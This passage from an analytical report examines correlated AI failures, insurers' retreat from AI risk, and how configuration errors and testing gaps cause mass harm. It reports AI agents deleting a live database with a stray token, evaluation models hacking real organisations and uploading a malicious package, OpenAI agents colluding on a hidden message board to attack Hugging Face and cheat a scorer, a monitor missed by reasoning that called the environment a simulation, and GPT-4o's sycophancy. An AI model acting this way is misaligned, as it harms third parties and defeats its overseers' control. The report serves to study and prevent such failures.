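The evidence on whether different models fail in similar ways is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that most models deviated in nearly the same pattern across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Different model versions may explain part of the disagreement. The kind of task probably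 matters too, so a hospital that wants a second model as a backup should compare the two on its own cases.

Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a monitor of another. If both models misread a payslip in the same way, the checker will approve the mistake, even without collusion. A second supplier still protects against an outage at the first.

### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 hospitals and each failure costs it $10 million. Expected claims are $100 million a year whether or not the hospitals share a system. If the systems are independent, claims will rarely exceed $200 million, so the insurer can charge each hospital somewhat more than $100,000 and keep a moderate reserve. If the hospitals share one system, the insurer will probably pay nothing for many years and then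 owe $10 billion at once.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims arriving together, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

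Insurers also often don't know which AI models their customers use, or for what, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer could therefore cover a hospital, a bank and a law firm without realising that one fault might produce claims from all three.

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The second removes only cover for personal and advertising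 injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work. These exclusions concern generative AI, so they probably would not apply to an older program that only scores benefit claims.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurers may not use the exclusions they are allowed, however. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it, and Jergler reports that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the exclusions until customers renew their policies.

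According to the Marketing AI Institute, the insurer Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. On those terms, a hospital might be covered if only its own system failed, but not if every hospital's system did.

Nine in ten of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed for the Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) were interested in insurance for generative AI risks. CSIS describes several such products. Munich Re pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, Armilla covers errors and fabricated output up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in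 June. A $50 million payout would cover less than a tenth of the benefits agency's $540 million loss.

Developers may not be able to pay the rest. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and its standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, except for some intellectual property claims. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity. Operators and the people harmed could therefore bear much of the cost of a large failure.

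The insurers' retreat is weak evidence of how large these losses will be, because insurers are also worried about ordinary lawsuits over copyright and false statements, and a 2025 survey at the Lloyd's insurance market found that most answers about AI were based on opinion instead of data. The retreat is stronger evidence that companies with money at stake don't know how to put a limit on the loss.

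### Questions to ask about a particular system

An assessor should first find out who and what depends on the system, including people who never use it and other software that acts on its output. Kolt and colleagues expect a system with few connections to pose less severe risks because a fault has fewer ways to spread, whereas agents that react to one another can spread a fault further. The operator should also ask its suppliers which model, data and cloud services they use, and who else relies on those services.

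The next step is to check whether anyone can undo what the system does. The benefits agency can repay missing money, but it can't easily reverse an eviction that resulted, and a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose. Some actions are reversible only for a while. For example, a bank may be able to recall a payment only within the first few hours, so if a fault takes a week to find, the earlier losses would be permanent.

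An AI system's speed matters mainly relative to how often somebody checks its work. Chubb warns customers that AI incidents can unfold faster than people respond. If an agent changes 1,000 accounts an hour and an employee reviews its work once a week, it could damage 168,000 accounts before the review. An hourly check would reduce that to about 1,000. Waiting for complete information before responding is risky, because most of the harm may have happened by the time the cause is clear.

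Finally, the assessor should ask what people would do if they had to switch the system off today. "We would go back to doing it by hand" is an adequate answer only if enough trained people are available. If the benefits agency has kept 20 caseworkers who can each process 50 claims a day, they will need 200 working days to process 200,000 claims.

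## Finding configuration errors

Configuration errors are easier to find in advance than unexpected behaviour or misuse, because the wrong setting is written down in something like an instruction file, a list of permissions or a rule about income. A reviewer could read it before it harms anyone. In the best-documented cases, though, reviewers either never saw the setting or saw it and noticed nothing wrong.

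### Instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on his social network, X. Three times in 2025, a change to its instructions caused trouble in public.

The first incident was minor. In February, someone at xAI added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI let users read Grok's instructions, and the company removed the line after several users spotted it. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and that he saw the quick discovery as a sign that the system was working.

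The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone altered Grok's instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Gizmodo reported that people who asked about unrelated things got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The following night, xAI published a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, saying that whoever made the change had got around its review process for such changes. The company promised further checks and began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

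A program would catch changes that skip review if it compared the instructions the system is running with the last approved copy every few minutes and raised an alarm when they differed.

That check might not have helped in July, because the fault came from an update xAI made on purpose. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, the company changed some code elsewhere in the system, which unexpectedly brought back instructions it had retired. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it disabled the bot 16 hours after the update. xAI also said it saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8, so Grok probably kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew.

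Most of the retired text looks harmless. One line was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which in a thread of extremist posts meant producing more extremism. Only the line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" might have worried a reviewer. Even xAI had to experiment to find out which lines were responsible. Reading instructions is therefore a weak check. A stronger one is to run the model with the complete text, assembled from every file, on the nastiest material the system is likely to receive.

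Neither episode comes close to mass harm on the available evidence. Many people may have seen the posts, but nobody has shown that the posts seriously harmed large numbers of people. The posts were also easy to notice, unlike a wrong income limit in a benefits assistant.

### Permissions and credentials

A credential is a password or token that proves to a computer that a person or program may do something. Giving a credential too much access is an old mistake, and it passes review because everything works and no error message appears. When a credential has too little access, an error message appears the same day and someone widens the access.

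On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. That volume held the live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

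The agent had found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disputes this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing narrower kinds of token that customers could have chosen. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

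The second fault was that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such period when a program deleted one through Railway's API, the interface for software. Railway knew this. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. A reviewer comparing the product with its documentation would therefore have found no discrepancy.

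Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but repair took much longer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails on top of a three-month-old backup. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Railway eventually recovered the data, and quotes Crane accepting that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

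The "confession" in Crane's title is a message the agent produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the data, and it lists the safety rules the agent had broken. The message is poor evidence of what led to the deletion, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. It is more useful to know that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and that nothing outside the model enforced those instructions.

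Operators can check for this kind of error by trying to damage a disposable copy of the system. They should gather every credential the agent could find, including those in files it has no reason to open, and attempt the actions that ought to fail. They should also restore a backup from time to time, which would have shown PocketOS how old its only separate copy was.

### Network boundaries

A network boundary determines which other computers a system can reach. It matters a lot when developers test a model's hacking skills, because they instruct the model to attack something. Anthropic uses "capture-the-flag" exercises for this, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

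In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the models had it from the start and, unlike OpenAI's, didn't need to break out.

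The models' instructions said there was no internet access. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain, and when the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to extend its attack. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

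Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. The earliest of the three dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts the first search had missed. An open path had therefore existed for about six months before anyone realised. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

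The fourth incident involved two configuration errors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software's set-up prevented this. It then broke into a third party's machine and stopped only when it ran out of its computing budget.

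Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that all four incidents happened in environments built by one contractor. This is a small-scale common-cause failure, and any other developer that used the same contractor would have had good reason to check its own tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular blamed human oversight in its post-mortem, but also argued that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access. If Irregular is right, some tests can't be fully isolated from the internet. The tester then has to specify which systems the model may attack, which Anthropic's instructions in these exercises didn't do.

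The error passed review because people on both sides accepted a statement about the environment without checking it. The check only requires trying to load a public website from inside the environment, by every route the model could use. Anthropic concedes that checking those routes beforehand, watching the logs as tests ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

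### Safeguard settings

Anthropic deliberately ran these tests without the misuse filters and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure what the models could do. This left the network boundary as the main protection. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, as saying that in such cases "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

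In ordinary use, a configuration error is more likely to be an accident. An engineer might turn off a filter to investigate a complaint and forget to turn it back on. A filter may only record harmful requests although the operator believes it blocks them, or it may cover the chat window but not the tools behind it. A review can miss all of these errors because a harmless request gets the same answer whether the filter works or not. To find them, someone has to test every route into the system with requests the filter should block and confirm that it blocks them.

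Replaying past incidents is a particularly good test of this kind. For a longer analysis in September 2026, Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three, and the filters used when its coding agent works unattended would have blocked two. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack because the model repeatedly wrote that the environment was a simulation. Confirming that this monitor was switched on would not have revealed that weakness.

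### Updates sent to everyone at once

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attack. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The model depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to keep up with new kinds of bot.

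At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access to it more precise. According to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), the query that built the feature file didn't specify a database, so under the new permissions it also returned duplicate entries from a second one. The file normally contained about 60 features, but the duplicates took it over the 200-feature limit in the software that handled traffic, and the software crashed.

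Although nothing was wrong with the model, the failure disrupted X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but Cloudflare didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

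Diagnosis took up most of that time. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked to Cloudflare like an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, also went down. The gradual rollout of the permissions didn't limit the damage, as gradual rollouts normally do, because the file that depended on them still went everywhere within minutes. It also made the fault harder to understand.

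Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software and saw no errors, but every visit got a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. For anyone judging AI systems, this failure is more worrying than a crash because it is harder to notice: a model that receives bad input may keep giving answers that look normal.

The change passed review because it was correct in itself. The mistake was an old assumption in a different piece of code, and Cloudflare trusted files it had generated itself. A simple program could have counted the features, looked for duplicates and refused to send the file. Cloudflare's planned fixes include checking its own files as strictly as customers' input and adding more switches that turn off a feature across the network.

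Some bad updates are much harder to detect because they make a system slightly worse without breaking it. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Anthropic's tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Operators who depend on a developer's updates can keep a few hundred of their own past cases with known answers and rerun them whenever the developer changes something.

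### Decision rules and thresholds

A model's output usually affects someone only after a rule turns it into a decision. One common rule is a threshold, such as a fraud score above which an agency opens a case.

Suppose an agency pays 2 million people, of whom 1%, or 20,000, are cheating. At a high threshold, its model flags 16,000 of the cheats and 9,900 honest people. A manager who wants to catch more fraud lowers the threshold, and the same model now flags 18,000 cheats and 99,000 honest people. The agency has accused another 89,100 innocent people to find 2,000 more cheats. It can truthfully report that it catches more fraud than before, and reviewers who look only at the fraud caught will approve the change. To see the problem, they would have to properly investigate a random sample of the people flagged.

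A bad rule caused serious damage in Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

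Averaging income over the year works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would truthfully report no income for the second half. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they were out of work, so the scheme would demand back the benefits they had received.

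In 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 for each person wrongly billed. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

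Robodebt has no simple error rate. The court found that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, so every demand that rested on it was invalid, even though some recipients may have been overpaid. Anyone with a hundred complete sets of payslips could have shown how badly averaging performed. Legal review caught the legal problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow this use of averaging, but officials went ahead anyway.

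Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and in some cases it spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people hadn't worked. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many people had stopped using their accounts and never saw the questionnaire. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest.

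The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015. The software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. (A widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, bringing the total to roughly 44,000 false findings. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, but 44% is still far too high. A supervisor who investigated ten of the automatic findings at random would have expected to find eight or nine of them wrong.

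Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 3,000 people. Most of the people falsely accused through MiDAS received none of that settlement.

Robodebt matched records and did arithmetic under a rule that officials had chosen, so it wasn't AI in any useful sense. MiDAS also relied mainly on fixed rules, and the EU's AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The two cases show the harm a wrong rule can do when a government enforces it, but they don't show that a trained model has caused mass harm. An AI model that followed the same rule perfectly would have done the same damage. AI might also have prevented some of the damage, because a system that could cheaply read every fortnightly payslip would have removed much of the reason for averaging.

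The length of time each fault lasted depended heavily on who could see it:

| Case | Who or what brought it to light | How long the fault lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An automated test | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Grok, July 2025 | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users on X | About a day |
| Anthropic's test environments | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's disclosure | At least 6 months |
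| MiDAS | Claimants and their lawyers | Nearly 2 years |
| Robodebt | Recipients, their lawyers and the courts | More than 4 years |

As in the hypothetical benefits office, each person accused through Robodebt or MiDAS could see only their own case. They also had to prove that the government was wrong, often about work they had done years earlier.

### Ordinary IT mistakes or something worse

Amazon has argued that these are ordinary mistakes. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or none. The disruption affected one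 service, used for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, The Stack reported, and Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Much of the evidence supports Amazon's view. An unfiltered database query brought down Cloudflare, and the harm from Robodebt came from simple division. Security engineers were warning about access tokens with excessive permissions and untested backups long before language models existed. If the causes are old, remedies already exist, and operators can apply them without waiting for new research.

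Gizmodo responded to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. That is true, but it doesn't show that agents make such errors more often than engineers. Showing that would require comparing how often each deletes the wrong thing when doing similar work, and none of these accounts includes that comparison.

There are still two good reasons to think AI makes configuration errors worse. The first is that instructions in ordinary language have no exact meaning. Once Cloudflare's engineers found the faulty query, they could say exactly why it returned duplicates, but nobody could have predicted from reading the instruction "reply to the post just like a human" what it would do in a thread full of Nazis. The same vagueness affects instructions meant to prevent harm. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the database despite a rule against destructive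 commands.

The second is that agents use access that nobody meant them to use. An ordinary script at PocketOS would have hit the mismatched credential, printed an error and stopped, without searching other files for a token. The overpowered token might then have done no harm for years, until a thief or a careless employee found it. Similarly, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests became dangerous because the models looked for another way to finish the task, and kept trying for 10 to 34 hours in each run. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on. This is too general, since one of Anthropic's models did stop when it concluded that its target was real. But the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript.

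In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless, and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly closed. But closing them would not have fixed the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

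To separate the two views, we can ask whether a person or an ordinary program with the same settings would probably have done the same harm. The answer is yes for Cloudflare, Robodebt and MiDAS, and probably no for PocketOS and Anthropic's tests. We can't judge the Kiro case without knowing what the engineer would have done. So far, the errors that didn't require AI have hurt far more people, mainly because they occurred in systems with power over the incomes of hundreds of thousands. Agents have mostly had less authority. As they get more, operators will have to review both what agents are supposed to do and everything they can access, including old, forgotten tokens and connections.

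## Finding unexpected behaviour that testing missed

People discover unexpected behaviour by running the system and examining what it does, because there is no wrong setting for a reviewer to find. Whether they discover it depends largely on how closely the tests resemble real use and on who monitors the system afterwards.

### Where the surprises come from

Rare inputs are the simplest cause. The hypothetical benefits office tested its assistant on monthly payslips and then received weekly ones. A claimant might be paid weekly by two employers, with a correction for an earlier week, and send a badly lit photograph of the payslip. Twenty such features, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways, and an office might test a few hundred of them.

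Long conversations and long tasks create situations that single test questions don't. A model works from the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything that follows. On long tasks, the software around a model often replaces older text with a summary that the model writes, and an error in the summary can remain after the evidence against it is gone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replays of a test incident from July 2026, the longer Anthropic's model Mythos 5 worked, the more often it described a real person as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

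Behaviour that testing missed is hard to find quickly. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff make wider use of agents based on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored use.

Some tasks can't be completed honestly. If the benefits office tells its assistant to close every case within a day, and a claimant's payslip is missing, the assistant can either miss the deadline or guess the claimant's income. A model that was rewarded in training for finishing tasks, but not for admitting failure, may well guess.

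Training on users' ratings can also change a model's behaviour. It teaches the model what people like, which isn't always good for them.

Finally, agents can react to one another's actions. Suppose a bank's agent treats a suspended benefit as a sign of financial trouble and freezes the claimant's account. The benefits agency's agent then treats the frozen account as a sign of fraud and extends the suspension. Both agents follow their operators' rules, and neither operator would discover the loop by testing its own agent alone.

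### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean tests. The same calculation applies to smaller operators. If the national benefits agency runs 1,000 clean tests before its assistant assesses 2 million people, up to 6,000 of them could still receive a wrong decision.

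Even this bound depends on conditions that real tests rarely meet. The tests must be independent, and 100 rewordings of each of 1,000 questions may give little more evidence than 1,000 tests. Whoever marks the answers must also recognise failures. If the marker misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Most importantly, the tests must have the same mix of cases as real use. A million tests on monthly payslips without a failure give no bound on the failure rate for people paid weekly.

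Real use can also be safer than the tests suggest, because developers often test with unusually difficult questions. A filter or a caseworker may catch failures before they do harm. If a later check stopped 99 of every 100 failures, the 30,000 would fall to 300, provided the check didn't miss the same problems as the model.

Testers can learn more from a limited number of tests by estimating how likely each query is to produce a particular bad response, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that never failed in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities and finds that the highest ones rise predictably as the number of queries grows. The researchers used this pattern to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Starting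 from 100,000 tests, such a forecast would cover 100 million queries, or a tenth of a day's use in the example.

### How well developers predict failure rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tested new models on real conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

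The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

However, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the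 test environment and the real product. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but at a billion replies a day, the same error would mean 352,000 failures a day instead of the predicted 17,000.

The study also shows that conventional tests look little like real use. When the researchers gave a model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave better during tests. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is a strong reason to use them.

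Simulation is still likely to miss very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including it, but a billion real conversations a day would include about 100. The method also generates only one new reply at a time, so it can't fully capture how a person and a model influence each other over weeks.

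Accurate forecasts also don't stay accurate. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of sound answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

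The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

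The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which training had partly rewarded the model for winning.

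Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its metrics were good. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A fault in a model that runs on the developer's own servers can therefore reach a vast number of people in two days and be removed in under a week.

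OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed, so the case shows that many people were exposed to a fault, not that many were harmed. Flattery that is only irritating in one reply may do more damage to someone who asks for advice every night. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Worse answers are especially hard to find when users like them, because the people best placed to report them have no reason to complain.

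OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when the A/B results are good. Because the tests target a known fault, the commitment is more likely to help with the next one, if managers really do delay a popular update because a few experienced testers dislike it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The agents in these tests were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public model, played a smaller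 part.

Impossible tasks were an important cause. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any exercise. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the result. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer OpenAI was actually using didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing from these efforts.

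About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they posted some 70,000 messages. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis, according to The Decoder.

The warnings began long before the attack:

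| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the tests can continue |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the service, tests resume, and agents rebuild the message board |
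| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents did it |

On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The discovery came ten weeks after the first message. Some evidence was available, but the managers who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, so they treated the outage as a narrower security problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the June alert.

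The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The break-in at the two companies was serious, but nothing in these accounts amounts to mass harm.

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections in its public products. It also allowed some agents far more computing for reasoning than those products offer. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may make the monitoring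 look better than it is, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

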